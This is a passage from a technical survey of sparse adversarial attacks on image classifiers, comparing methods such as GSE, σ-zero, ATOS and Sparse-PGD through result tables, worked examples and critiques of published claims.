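| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | Frank-Wolfe | 47.4% | 13,760 | 3.79 | 16,345 | 1.81 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | GSE | 100% | 941 | 5.11 | 1,964 | 1.95 |
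| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | StrAttack | 100% | 3,589 | 10.8 | 8,152 | 2.03 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | Frank-Wolfe | 57.9% | 7,515 | 5.67 | 9,152 | 3.04 |

GSE changed about a third as many pixels as StrAttack on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter as many on ImageNet, and its perturbations were smaller in Euclidean size. The Frank-Wolfe attack produced fewer clusters than GSE on ResNet50, but it failed on more than half the images and changed eight times as many pixels.

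The cluster counts are less dependable than the pixel counts. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, StrAttack's average cluster count rose from 5.4 in the 2023 version of Sadiku and colleagues' paper to 10.1 in the 2025 version, while its average pixel count stayed almost the same (232 and 231). Neither version specifies whether pixels that touch only at a corner count as adjacent, and a change in that rule might explain the higher cluster count.

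Targeted attacks were harder. With random target labels, GSE changed an average of 12,014 pixels on ResNet50, compared with 15,071 for StrAttack. GSE's changes covered 13.4% of the image and formed 14.6 clusters on average, so they were not confined to a small patch. On the vision transformer, GSE changed only 2,667 pixels.

### Checking the headline gains

For targeted attacks, the abstract of the 2025 version reports gains in group sparsity of 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet. These percentages are reductions in the number of touched windows, but each is measured against a different competing attack. The table lists the competing attack for each published gain, along with the gain over StrAttack, which succeeded on every image in all six settings.

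| Setting | Published gain | Rival (its success rate) | Gain over StrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20, untargeted | 70.2% | Frank-Wolfe (94.6%) | 58.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, untargeted | 70.7% | StrAttack (100%) | 70.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, untargeted | 76% | StrAttack (100%) | 75.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20, targeted | 50.9% | StrAttack (100%) | 50.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, targeted | 20% | StrAttack (100%) | 20.1% |
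| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, targeted | 38.4% | Frank-Wolfe (11.2%) | 65.8% |

The headline figure for ImageNet comes from the vision transformer and compares GSE with Frank-Wolfe, which succeeded 11.2% of the time. The Frank-Wolfe average covers only those successes, which were probably the easy cases, while GSE's average covers every case. Against StrAttack, the gain is 65.8% on the same network but only 20% on ResNet50, so no single number describes the ImageNet results well. The 70.2% gain for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 overstates GSE's advantage, because it is measured against the weaker of its two rivals.

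Sadiku and colleagues report that GSE changes 0.5% of the pixels in untargeted attacks on ResNet50, which also seems to be a mistake. Their ImageNet images have 299 × 299 = 89,401 pixels, so 1,629 changed pixels are 1.8% of the image. The 13.4% they report for targeted attacks does match this image size.

### The length of phase one

One experiment varied the length of phase one on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet50. The attack always succeeded. Half of the ten lengths tested are shown here:

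| Iterations in phase one | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 16.3 | 10.5 | 8.11 | 5.90 | 4.36 |
| Touched windows | 3,529 | 3,442 | 3,356 | 3,048 | 2,656 |
| Changed pixels | 1,260 | 1,437 | 1,558 | 1,462 | 1,433 |
| Euclidean size | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

A longer phase one gives more compact perturbations. Increasing it from 10 to 100 iterations reduces the number of clusters by almost three quarters and the number of touched windows by a quarter. This is good evidence that the changing weights gather the perturbed pixels into regions. The longer phase perturbs only slightly more pixels and does not increase the perturbation's Euclidean size.

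The published setting for ImageNet, 50 iterations, is an odd choice because it changed the most pixels of all ten lengths. The grid search was meant to minimise pixels plus clusters, but on these 1,000 images that sum is highest at 50 iterations (1,566) and lowest at 10 (1,276). A phase one of 100 iterations beats 50 on pixels, clusters and windows, and the change has almost the same Euclidean size. GSE could probably have done better on ImageNet than the main results show.

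The experiment doesn't measure how much the half-quasinorm penalty contributes. One could adjust λ in the same way with soft or hard thresholding, but Sadiku and colleagues report no such test. StrAttack and the Frank-Wolfe attack differ from GSE in the penalty and in how they form groups, and they have no comparable second phase. GSE's lead over them therefore doesn't show that a non-convex penalty is better than a convex one.

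### Where the lead shrinks

The homotopy attack and SAPF performed more like GSE. Sadiku and colleagues compared the three on only 100 CIFAR-10 images because the homotopy attack was so slow. All three always succeeded. In targeted attacks they changed similar numbers of pixels: 107 for GSE, 109 for SAPF and 113 for the homotopy attack. GSE's changes were more compact, with 301 touched windows compared with 346 and 394, but they were also the largest in Euclidean size. Sadiku and colleagues describe the other two attacks as only slightly better on that measure, but in untargeted attacks SAPF's average was 0.41 and GSE's was 0.76.

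GSE also did less well on a WideResNet, a wider network for CIFAR-10. In untargeted attacks it changed only 7% fewer pixels than StrAttack (73.1 against 78.9), although it still touched 21% fewer windows. Its targeted attacks succeeded 94.8% of the time on average and 85.2% for the hardest target label, while StrAttack reached 98.8% and 93.1%. The 100% success rate in the abstract therefore doesn't hold for every network in the paper.

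Sadiku and colleagues also attacked a ResNet50 that had been through adversarial training, with 10,000 ImageNet images:

| Attack | Success rate | Changed pixels | Touched windows | Euclidean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | 98.5% | 14,246 | 20,990 | 13.9 |
| StrAttack | 100% | 16,163 | 22,097 | 13.2 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 35.1% | 26,542 | 25,956 | 15.6 |

GSE changes fewer pixels than StrAttack, but its lead falls from 78% on the ordinary ResNet50 to 12% here. GSE's failures don't explain the remaining lead, because even if each failure counted as a change to all 89,401 pixels, GSE's average would be about 15,400, still below StrAttack's.

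The robust model defended against GSE better than Sadiku and colleagues suggest when they take these results as a sign that robust models struggle against it. GSE had to change about 16% of the image's pixels, almost nine times as many as on the ordinary ResNet50, and the Euclidean size of the change rose from 1.5 to 13.9. The model had been trained to resist changes of Euclidean size up to 3, so the average attack was more than four times larger than any it was trained for.

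Heshmati and colleagues, who developed the rival attack ATOS, reran GSE on other networks. Its untargeted attacks succeeded on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images, 98.4% of ImageNet images with a ResNet152 and all ImageNet images with a small vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, GSE changed 29 pixels and touched 150 windows on average. A single 5 × 5 square well inside the image has 25 pixels and touches 144 windows, so a typical attack in this test probably covered little more than one such square.

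## Smooth approximations of the count: σ-zero and ATOS

Most of the attacks above use a proximal operator because the count and similar non-convex penalties have no usable gradient at zero. σ-zero and ATOS ("attack through overlapping sparsity") replace the count with a smooth approximation, so ordinary gradient descent can lower the loss and the penalty together. σ-zero aims to minimise the number of changed elements, while ATOS can minimise the number of changed elements, pixels or regions.

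### Two smooth counts

The count adds 1 for each element that changes. For an element that changes by x, σ-zero instead adds x²/(x² + σ), and ATOS adds 1 − exp(−x²/(2σ²)). Both terms are zero for an unchanged element and rise towards 1 as the change grows. They rise more steeply when σ is smaller, and their sums approach the count as σ tends to 0.

σ-zero keeps σ at 0.001. The table sets 2σ² to 0.001 in ATOS's formula too, so that the two curves agree near zero.

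| Change x | σ-zero's term | ATOS's term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 1.00 |

A change of 0.5 therefore counts as almost 1, and a change of 0.01 counts as about 0.1. The curves differ more in slope than in height. At x = 0.1, the slope is 1.65 for σ-zero's term and 0.009 for ATOS's, so gradient descent on ATOS's term would barely shrink that change further.

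Both curves are flat at zero, whereas the slope of the half-quasinorm penalty is infinite there. A gradient method can therefore start from the unchanged image without getting stuck. But a flat penalty can't hold an element at exactly zero. If the loss has any slope for that element, the slopes of the loss and the penalty balance at a small non-zero change. Smoothing reintroduces the tiny changes that thresholding removes, so both attacks need an extra step to delete them.

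### Shrinking σ in stages

The idea comes from signal processing. Mohimani, Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2008), in *A fast approach for overcomplete sparse decomposition based on smoothed L0 norm*, used smooth counts to find sparse solutions to linear equations. They list both formulas but build their algorithm on the exponential one. The algorithm starts with a large σ and lowers it in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's result.

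The first section's example shows why. In it, the model errs once the perturbation reaches the line 2δ₁ + 3δ₂ = 3, and (0, 1) is one of the two sparsest points on that line. For a very large σ, the exponential count is lowest at the point on the line closest to the origin, about (0.46, 0.69). The minimum moves to (0.41, 0.73) at σ = 1, to (0.11, 0.92) at σ = 0.5, and practically to (0, 1) at σ = 0.25. An algorithm that started at (0.46, 0.69) with σ = 0.05 would not move, because the slope there is below 10⁻¹⁵.

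On their linear problems, Mohimani and colleagues matched the accuracy of standard ℓ1 solvers at 100 to 1,000 times the speed. Their proof that the method reaches the sparsest solution assumes that every stage finds its best point, which gradient steps can't guarantee.

ATOS follows this schedule, but σ-zero doesn't need it, because its curve flattens much more slowly. With σ at 0.001, σ-zero's term has a slope of 0.016 at x = 0.5. The exponential term in the table has a slope of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶ there, which is too small to represent in the single-precision numbers that networks normally use.

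### σ-zero's objective has no weight to tune

Cinà and colleagues presented σ-zero at the ICLR conference in 2025. The attack is untargeted and solves

minimise L(x + δ) + (1/d)·Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ)

with all altered values between 0 and 1. L is the margin, with negative margins treated as zero, plus 1 if the model is still right. The penalty is an average of terms below 1, so it is itself below 1. Every successful perturbation therefore has an objective below 1, and every failed one has an objective of at least 1. If any attack exists, the lowest point of the objective is a successful attack, without a search for λ.

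The added 1 doesn't affect the steps, because the algorithm sets its gradient to zero. The gradient works without a λ because the two terms hardly ever compete. On a CIFAR-10 image, the penalty's slope for one element never exceeds about 0.007. While the model classifies the image correctly, the margin's slope is usually steeper than that for any element that matters to the attack. Once the model is wrong, the margin term is zero and only the penalty has a gradient. The attack therefore alternates between looking for a perturbation that causes a misclassification and shrinking the one it has found.

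### A threshold that follows success and failure

Each iteration of σ-zero has six steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest entry becomes 1 or −1.
2. Move against this gradient with step size η, then clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero.
4. Lower η, which starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve.
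5. If the model is wrong, raise τ by 0.01η. If it is right, lower τ by the same amount.
6. If the model is wrong and this perturbation has the fewest changed elements so far, store it.

The threshold starts at 0.3, or about 77 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so at first only large changes survive.

Suppose that late in a run η is 0.05, τ is 0.06, and a successful perturbation changes two elements by 0.5 and 0.1. The penalty is about 100 times steeper for the smaller change, so after the division in step 1, that change shrinks by the full 0.05 and the larger one by only 0.0005. This leaves 0.4995 and 0.05, and the threshold sets the second to zero because it is below τ. If the model still misclassifies the input, the attack stores the one-element perturbation and raises τ by 0.0005. Otherwise, τ falls by 0.0005 and the margin contributes to the gradient again.

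For changes much larger than √σ, the slope of the penalty is close to 2σ/x³. The division in step 1 cancels the factor 2σ, so σ has almost no effect on the direction of the step. This would explain why the attack is so insensitive to σ. When Cinà and colleagues varied σ from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 on a robust CIFAR-10 network, the median number of changed elements stayed between 12 and 14. Difficult cases did suffer at σ = 0.1, where between 90% and 97% of attacks succeeded by changing at most 100 elements, compared with more than 99% at the lower values.

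### Removing parts of σ-zero

Cinà and colleagues also tested versions of the attack with parts missing, on two CIFAR-10 networks. The published table labels these as other models, but the results of the full attack match two networks trained against ℓ1 attacks. All versions always succeeded, with these median numbers of changed elements out of 3,072:

| Version | First network | Second network |
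|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 32 | 20 |
| Threshold fixed | 32 | 21 |
| No gradient normalisation | 65 | 46 |
| Threshold fixed, no normalisation | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |
| Smooth count alone | 3,004 | 3,064 |

With only the smooth count, the attack changes nearly every element, as expected from a penalty that is flat at zero. The threshold makes the result sparse. Moving the threshold up and down matters much less than having one, at least when the attack also normalises the gradient. The moving threshold mainly helped on the second network, where it raised the share of attacks that succeed by changing at most 50 elements from 79.8% to 82.9%.

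Every version tested includes the smooth count, so its contribution is unknown. Without it, the gradient would vanish after each success, and only the rising threshold could make the perturbation sparser, though that might still work fairly well.

### FMN and a moving budget

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) presents the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). FMN limits the number of changed elements to k, and adjusts k during the run, instead of using a penalty. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the margin, with the gradient scaled to Euclidean length 1, and keeps only the k largest changes.

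Until its first success, FMN estimates the budget it needs by assuming that the margin falls linearly. After that, it multiplies the budget k by 1 − γ when the attack succeeds and by 1 + γ when it fails. With k = 40 and γ = 0.05, the next budget is 38 after a success and 42 after a failure. γ shrinks over the run, so the budget changes less at each step.

PDPGD, FMN and σ-zero each adjust one quantity according to whether the model currently misclassifies the input. PDPGD adjusts the weight of the penalty, FMN the number of changes allowed, k, and σ-zero the smallest change allowed. FMN always keeps the k largest changes, even if the next largest is almost equal to the smallest one kept. σ-zero removes changes below its threshold, so the number left can vary from one iteration to the next.

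### How σ-zero performed

One of the test networks was a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against small peak changes. The results for σ-zero and three of its rivals, each with 1,000 iterations, were:

| Attack | Median changed elements | Success with at most 24 elements |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 11 | 76.5% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack | 16 | 66.0% |
| FMN | 26 | 48.9% |
| PDPGD | 63 | 26.8% |

All four succeeded on every image when the number of changes was unlimited. When Cinà and colleagues cut the run to 100 iterations, σ-zero still always succeeded, but its median rose to 16. FMN's success rate fell to 81%.

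On an ordinary ResNet-18 for ImageNet, σ-zero needed to change a median of 5 elements and FMN needed to change 12. On three robust ImageNet networks, the medians were 3, 13 and 23 for σ-zero and 9, 25 and 58 for FMN. The Brendel-Bethge attack came closer to σ-zero, with medians of 7 on the ordinary network and 4, 14 and 31 on the robust ones, but it took three to four minutes per image, while σ-zero took one to six seconds.

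The medians include images that the network misclassifies without any attack, which count as needing zero changes. The first robust network misclassifies about 37% of ImageNet images, so its median of 3 falls among the fifth of its correctly classified images that are easiest to attack. This median therefore doesn't show that the robust network is easier to fool than the ordinary one. On two further robust networks, the median was zero for every attack, so it can't be used to compare the attacks.

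Part of σ-zero's lead comes from how its rivals were set up. Pintor and colleagues tuned FMN for the data set and reported a median of 17 on the same CIFAR-10 network, not 26. When they ran FMN with several settings and starting points for each image and kept the best result, the median was 11, the same as σ-zero's. That took about a dozen runs per image, while σ-zero used one run with the same settings for all networks. PDPGD also had only one run here, although Matyasko and Chau gave it up to 100 restarts. σ-zero also scored above FMN in *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark that shares some authors with σ-zero.

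σ-zero can also work with a fixed budget, by stopping as soon as it finds a small enough perturbation. Cinà and colleagues say that it beat attacks designed for fixed budgets on 17 of 18 networks. This is about right for the larger budgets. With 50 elements, σ-zero had the highest or joint highest success rate on 11 of 12 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and with 100 elements it led on all six ImageNet networks. With 24 elements, however, another attack did better on five of the 12. The winner was either Sparse-PGD or Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. Its lead was never more than one percentage point, so σ-zero's result is still a good estimate of robustness on these networks.

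### ATOS: a smooth count of regions

σ-zero treats every element separately. In October 2025, Heshmati and colleagues extended the exponential count to groups, including overlapping ones. Their penalty is

R(δ) = Σ (1 − exp(−‖δ_g‖²/(2σ²)))

where the sum runs over all groups g and ‖δ_g‖ is the Euclidean size of the perturbation inside a group. For a very small σ, each group with any change adds 1 to the sum.

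The gradient for element j is

∂R/∂δⱼ = (δⱼ/σ²)·Σ exp(−‖δ_g‖²/(2σ²))

where this sum covers only the groups that contain j. The exponential is close to 1 for a nearly unchanged group and close to zero for a strongly changed one. An element therefore feels a pull towards zero mainly from groups that have hardly changed.

Suppose there are three elements in two overlapping groups, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The changes are (0.3, 0.05, 0), and σ is 0.1. The exponential is 0.01 for the first group and 0.88 for the second, so the slope of the penalty with respect to the middle element is 5 × 0.89 = 4.5. If the middle element belonged only to the first group, the slope would be about 0.05. The perturbation stays compact because changing more elements in an already changed group adds almost nothing to the penalty, while spreading into a new group adds a lot.

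ATOS needs only this gradient, a plain sum over windows, while StrAttack has to keep a copy of the perturbation for every overlapping window.

### Elements, pixels or regions

The choice of groups determines the kind of attack. If each element is its own group, the penalty is a smooth count of elements. If each group holds the three colour values of one pixel, the penalty is a smooth count of pixels. For attacks on regions, the groups are sliding windows of n × n pixels with stride s, as in StrAttack.

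For CIFAR-10, Heshmati and colleagues use 4 × 4 windows with a stride of 1, so a pixel well inside the image belongs to 16 windows. For ImageNet they use 16 × 16 windows with a stride of 2, so such a pixel belongs to 64. This number is n²/s² for window width n and stride s, and the computation needed for the penalty grows with it. When the stride is at most half the window width, neighbouring windows share at least half their width, so the penalty links every part of the image to the parts around it. If the stride were larger than the window, some pixels would belong to no window and the attack could change them without penalty.

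The full objective is

minimise λ·L(x + δ) + λ_s·σ²·R(δ) + λ_∞·P(δ)

where L is the cross-entropy of a target label and P is an optional term that limits the peak change. In an untargeted attack, the target in each iteration is the wrong label with the highest current probability.

### From σ = √3 to 0.003

The smooth count of a single group is convex as long as the group's Euclidean size is at most σ. A pixel has three colour values, each of which can change by at most 1, so the pixel's change has a Euclidean size of at most √(1 + 1 + 1) = √3. The pixel attack therefore starts at σ = √3, about 1.73, where the whole penalty is convex, although the loss is still non-convex.

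ATOS halves σ every 200 iterations, reaching √3/2⁹, or about 0.003, in the tenth and last stage. The table shows how much two pixels, with changes of Euclidean size 0.5 and 0.05, add to R as σ shrinks. The last column gives the strongest pull towards zero that the penalty can exert on a pixel if λ_s = 1.

| Stage | σ | Pixel of size 0.5 | Pixel of size 0.05 | Strongest pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
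| 1 | 1.73 | 0.041 | 0.0004 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.026 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.027 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.0034 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

In the first stage, the larger change adds about 100 times as much to the penalty as the smaller one, as it would with a squared Euclidean norm. In the last stage, each adds 1.

The factor σ² in the objective keeps the penalty's gradient for pixel changes near zero the same in every stage. Mohimani and colleagues similarly shrink their steps with σ² because the curve gets narrower as σ falls, and steps of the old length would jump across it. The factor also weakens the penalty overall. In the last stage, the penalty has practically no effect on a pixel change of size 0.05, so it can only remove much smaller changes. By then, the earlier stages have largely determined which pixels keep large changes.

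For regions, ATOS starts σ below the value that guarantees convexity. With 4 × 4 windows, the published condition would require a σ of about 12, because an element shares windows with up to 146 others. Heshmati and colleagues recommend a formula that gives about 4.8, since a higher start would slow the attack. They also prove, under several conditions, that ATOS converges to a critical point.

### The peak-change term and the final rounding

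The gradient of the peak change depends only on the largest entry, so each step would shrink only that element. ATOS instead shares the step among all elements close to the peak, giving element i a weight proportional to exp(p·|δᵢ|), with the weights adding up to 1. With the published setting of p = 10,000 and changes of 0.05, 0.0499 and 0.03, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and practically zero, so the term lowers the two largest changes together and barely affects the third.

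Heshmati and colleagues present this term as a replacement for the fixed cap that StrAttack and the homotopy attack place on each change. But their version for pixels still caps each change, at twice an estimated peak. On CIFAR-10, the estimate for untargeted attacks is 0.03, so no element can change by more than 0.06.

ATOS has no threshold inside its loop, so only the final rounding removes tiny changes. In the pixel attack on CIFAR-10, λ starts at 0.0125 and λ_s is 1. If the loss has a slope of 0.1 for one element of an otherwise unchanged pixel, then in the last stage the loss and the penalty balance at a change of about 0.0014. This is about a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, so rounding resets it to zero. If the rounded image fails to fool the model, ATOS doubles λ and starts again from the unchanged image.

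### ATOS on single pixels

Heshmati and colleagues compared the element and pixel versions on a small CIFAR-10 network with 79.5% accuracy. In untargeted attacks, the element version changed an average of 14 elements across 10 pixels, while the pixel version changed an average of 18 elements across 6 pixels. The pixel version also changed slightly fewer pixels than Croce and Hein's projected-gradient attack, which changed 7.

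On ImageNet with a ResNet152, the pixel version of ATOS changed 98 pixels, against 393 for Croce and Hein's attack and 503 for the gradual sparse attack with the SCAD penalty. The order was reversed on a small vision transformer, where ATOS changed 211 pixels, Croce and Hein's attack 170 and the gradual sparse attack 142, although the last failed on 0.1% of the images. ATOS changed the fewest pixels in the other five of the six settings. The paper says the one exception was a ResNet152 test, but according to its own figures ATOS changed the fewest pixels in that test and the exception was the vision transformer. The comparison doesn't include σ-zero.

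### ATOS against GSE

GSE was the main competing method for regions. "Targeted" here means that the attack had to produce the model's least likely label. Touched windows are 8 × 8 pixels. ATOS always succeeded, and GSE's success rates were between 98.4% and 100%. The attacks in this table had no peak-change term.

| Network and task | Pixels, ATOS | Pixels, GSE | Windows, ATOS | Windows, GSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
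| CIFAR-10 network, untargeted | 15 | 29 | 146 | 150 |
| CIFAR-10 network, targeted | 52 | 75 | 259 | 267 |
| ResNet152, untargeted | 666 | 558 | 998 | 1,392 |
| ResNet152, targeted | 1,957 | 2,953 | 2,261 | 5,830 |
| Vision transformer, untargeted | 860 | 374 | 860 | 1,107 |
| Vision transformer, targeted | 2,644 | 2,325 | 2,644 | 5,113 |

ATOS touches fewer windows in all six settings, though only about 3% fewer on CIFAR-10. It changes fewer pixels in only three of the six, although Heshmati and colleagues claim an advantage in most cases. In the untargeted attack on the vision transformer, it changes more than twice as many pixels as GSE.

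This pattern is consistent with ATOS's penalty. ATOS minimises a smooth count of touched windows, so it should do well on the window count reported here, even though that count uses a different window size. Once a window has changed, the penalty hardly discourages further changes within it, so the number of changed pixels can rise.

The two rows for the vision transformer may be unreliable because the pixel and window counts for ATOS are identical, which is very unlikely for real averages. For example, a square of 29 × 29 pixels well inside an image has 841 pixels but touches 36 × 36 = 1,296 windows. The two counts can match only if the changes are in a corner of the image. Identical pairs also appear twice in the comparison with StrAttack, so one column probably contains copied values.

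If 860 is the pixel count, a single compact region of that size away from the edges would touch about 1,300 windows, more than GSE's 1,107, and ATOS would have five wins instead of six. If 860 and 2,644 are the window counts, the pixel counts must be lower, perhaps below 500 and 2,000. ATOS would then beat GSE on pixels in the targeted attack, and the claim about most cases could be true.

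## A fixed number of pixels or patches: Sparse-PGD

σ-zero and ATOS try to make the perturbation small. Sparse-PGD, which Zhong and Liu revised in November 2025, instead works in the budget form: it may change at most k pixels, each by any amount that keeps its values between 0 and 1. Its loss L is minus the cross-entropy of the true label. The attack is also fast enough to supply attacked images during training.

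### Why plain projection gets stuck

The obvious method is to take a gradient step and then move to the nearest perturbation within the budget. Croce and Hein did this in 2019 with an attack called PGD0, whose projection is exact. It clips each pixel's proposed change v to the nearest permitted change c and computes ‖v‖² − ‖v − c‖². The homotopy attack compares this quantity with 2αλ, whereas PGD0 keeps the clipped changes at the k pixels where it is largest and sets all other changes to zero.

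The reset causes the problem. Suppose an image has five grey pixels with the value 0.5, so each can change by up to 0.5 in either direction, and the attack can change at most two of them. Assume for simplicity that the loss is linear, and that brightening the pixels lowers it by 0.5, 2, −1, 4 and −0.5 per unit, respectively. The best attack brightens pixels 2 and 4 fully, which lowers the loss by 3.

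PGD0 starts from (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, 0) with a step size of 0.05. The first gradient step gives (0.225, 0.3, −0.05, 0.2, −0.025), and the projection keeps the first two pixels and sets the rest to zero. The next gradient step gives (0.25, 0.4, −0.05, 0.2, −0.025). Because the projection resets pixel 4 to zero every time, it never gets past 0.2, while pixel 1 keeps growing. PGD0 ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), which lowers the loss by only 1.25.

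A step size of 0.1 would bring pixel 4 in at once. In a real network, though, a longer step relies more on the gradient, which predicts the effect of large changes poorly. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) also describes PGD0 as prone to local optima.

### Separating where from how much

One way around this is to write the perturbation as an array of magnitudes multiplied by a mask that selects the pixels. A pixel can then keep its magnitude even while the mask leaves it out.

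SAPF, the 2020 attack that Zhu and colleagues compared with theirs, does this for each element. It limits the number of ones in a binary mask of zeros and ones, and uses a version of ADMM for integer problems that replaces the binary constraint with two continuous constraints. A vector of n entries is binary exactly when every entry lies between 0 and 1 and the vector is at Euclidean distance √n/2 from the point whose entries are all ½. ADMM can handle each constraint with a separate copy of the mask.

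SAPF has not worked well at tight budgets on large images. *AutoAdversary* (2022) reports that the official code did not converge on ImageNet, and instead quotes SAPF's published average of 37,275 changed elements.

*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the mask, letting its entries take any value from 0 to 1 as long as they add up to at most k. Frank-Wolfe steps update both arrays. For the mask, the linear step puts a 1 at the k elements with the most favourable gradient, and the new mask is a weighted average of this and the old one. The averaged mask can change more than k elements. With k = 2, for example, averaging (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) equally gives four entries of 0.5, which add up to 2 but change four elements.

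In targeted attacks on ImageNet with no effective cap on the size of each change, SAIF fooled Inception-v3 on 56% of images with a budget of 100 elements, while the homotopy attack never succeeded. With 600 elements, SAIF succeeded on 100% of images and the homotopy attack on 91%. Imtiaz and colleagues also report a success rate of zero for the homotopy attack at every budget on a ResNet-50, so it probably did not run properly there.

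### How Sparse-PGD chooses pixels

Sparse-PGD keeps a strict mask of zeros and ones but derives it from a continuous score for each pixel. Scores and magnitudes start at random. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of L at the current perturbation.
2. Move the magnitudes by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers L, using only the sign of the gradient. Clip them to the permitted range.
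3. Scale the gradient for the scores to Euclidean length 1 and move the scores by β times the result, again so as to lower L.
4. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 elsewhere.
5. Stop if the model is wrong. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, draw new random scores.

Step 3 needs a gradient for the scores, but a small change in a score usually doesn't change which scores are in the top k, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhong and Liu therefore ignore the selection when computing the gradient and treat the mask as σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score. The gradient for a score is the product of the slope of the loss at that pixel, the pixel's magnitude and the slope of σ. For colour images, this product is summed over the three colour values.

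Step 2 has two versions. The projected version multiplies the gradient by the mask, so only the magnitudes of the k selected pixels change. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by σ(s) instead. Because σ(s) is always positive and the step uses only signs, every magnitude moves by the full α.

The table follows the unprojected version through two steps of the five-pixel example, with α = 0.25 and β = 1.

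| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Magnitude at the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score after step 1 | 0.34 | 1.07 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Magnitude after step 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Score after step 2 | 0.52 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Magnitude after step 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

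In the first step, pixel 4's score doesn't change because its magnitude is zero. But that step raises the magnitude to 0.25, so in the second step the steep slope at pixel 4 lifts its score above pixel 1's. The mask now selects pixels 2 and 4, and the perturbation is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which is the best possible.

The projected version would have left pixel 4 at zero until a restart happened to select it. With random starting magnitudes, an unselected pixel is more likely to have the wrong sign than to be exactly zero, and the wrong sign lowers its score.

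An experiment on a network trained against ℓ1 attacks tested the parts of Sparse-PGD. Under PGD0 without restarts, the network's robust accuracy was 49.4%. Splitting the perturbation into mask and magnitudes, with no other change, weakened the attack and raised robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and drawing new scores when the mask stalls lowered it further to 18.1%.

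### Results with 20 pixels, and Sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu also ran *Sparse-RS* (2020), a black-box random search that needs only the model's scores for each label. It keeps a set of k changed pixels, tries replacing some of them, and accepts the replacement if the loss improves.

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, the projected version and Sparse-RS, in that order, with up to 10,000 iterations each. Only images that survive one attack go on to the next. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 changed pixels. The Sparse-PGD column gives the result of whichever version did better.

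| Network trained on | No attack | PGD0 | SAIF | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 93.9% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small peak changes | 92.4% | 26.9% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Small Euclidean changes | 91.8% | 25.5% | 57.3% | 15.8% | 18.8% | 14.1% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 80.7% | 39.8% | 55.6% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| PGD0 attacks | 90.0% | 61.1% | 67.9% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
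| Sparse-PGD attacks | 89.8% | 86.1% | 84.9% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Sparse-PGD beats the other gradient-based attacks in every row, but not always elsewhere. On a network trained with Sparse-PGD on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SAIF lowered accuracy to 69.0% and Sparse-PGD only to 77.8%.

The last two rows show why Sparse-AutoAttack includes a search without gradients. Training on a gradient-based attack can leave a network whose gradients no longer point towards successful attacks, which is called gradient masking. On the network trained with Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS accounts for nearly all of the drop in accuracy below 81.7%. The 61.7% therefore depends on a random search that was still improving when it reached its limit of 10,000 iterations.

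For 1,000 images on this network, each version of Sparse-PGD took about 45 minutes, Sparse-RS 59 minutes and PGD0 more than 12 hours. With only a few hundred iterations, Sparse-PGD is much stronger than Sparse-RS on the other networks.

### Masks made of patches

For patches, Sparse-PGD scores each possible patch position instead of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 28 × 28 = 784 positions for a 5 × 5 patch. The attack selects the k positions with the highest scores and turns them into a pixel mask with a transposed convolution, which places a copy of the patch at each selected position and adds the copies. Where patches overlap, the sum exceeds 1, so the attack clips it to 1.

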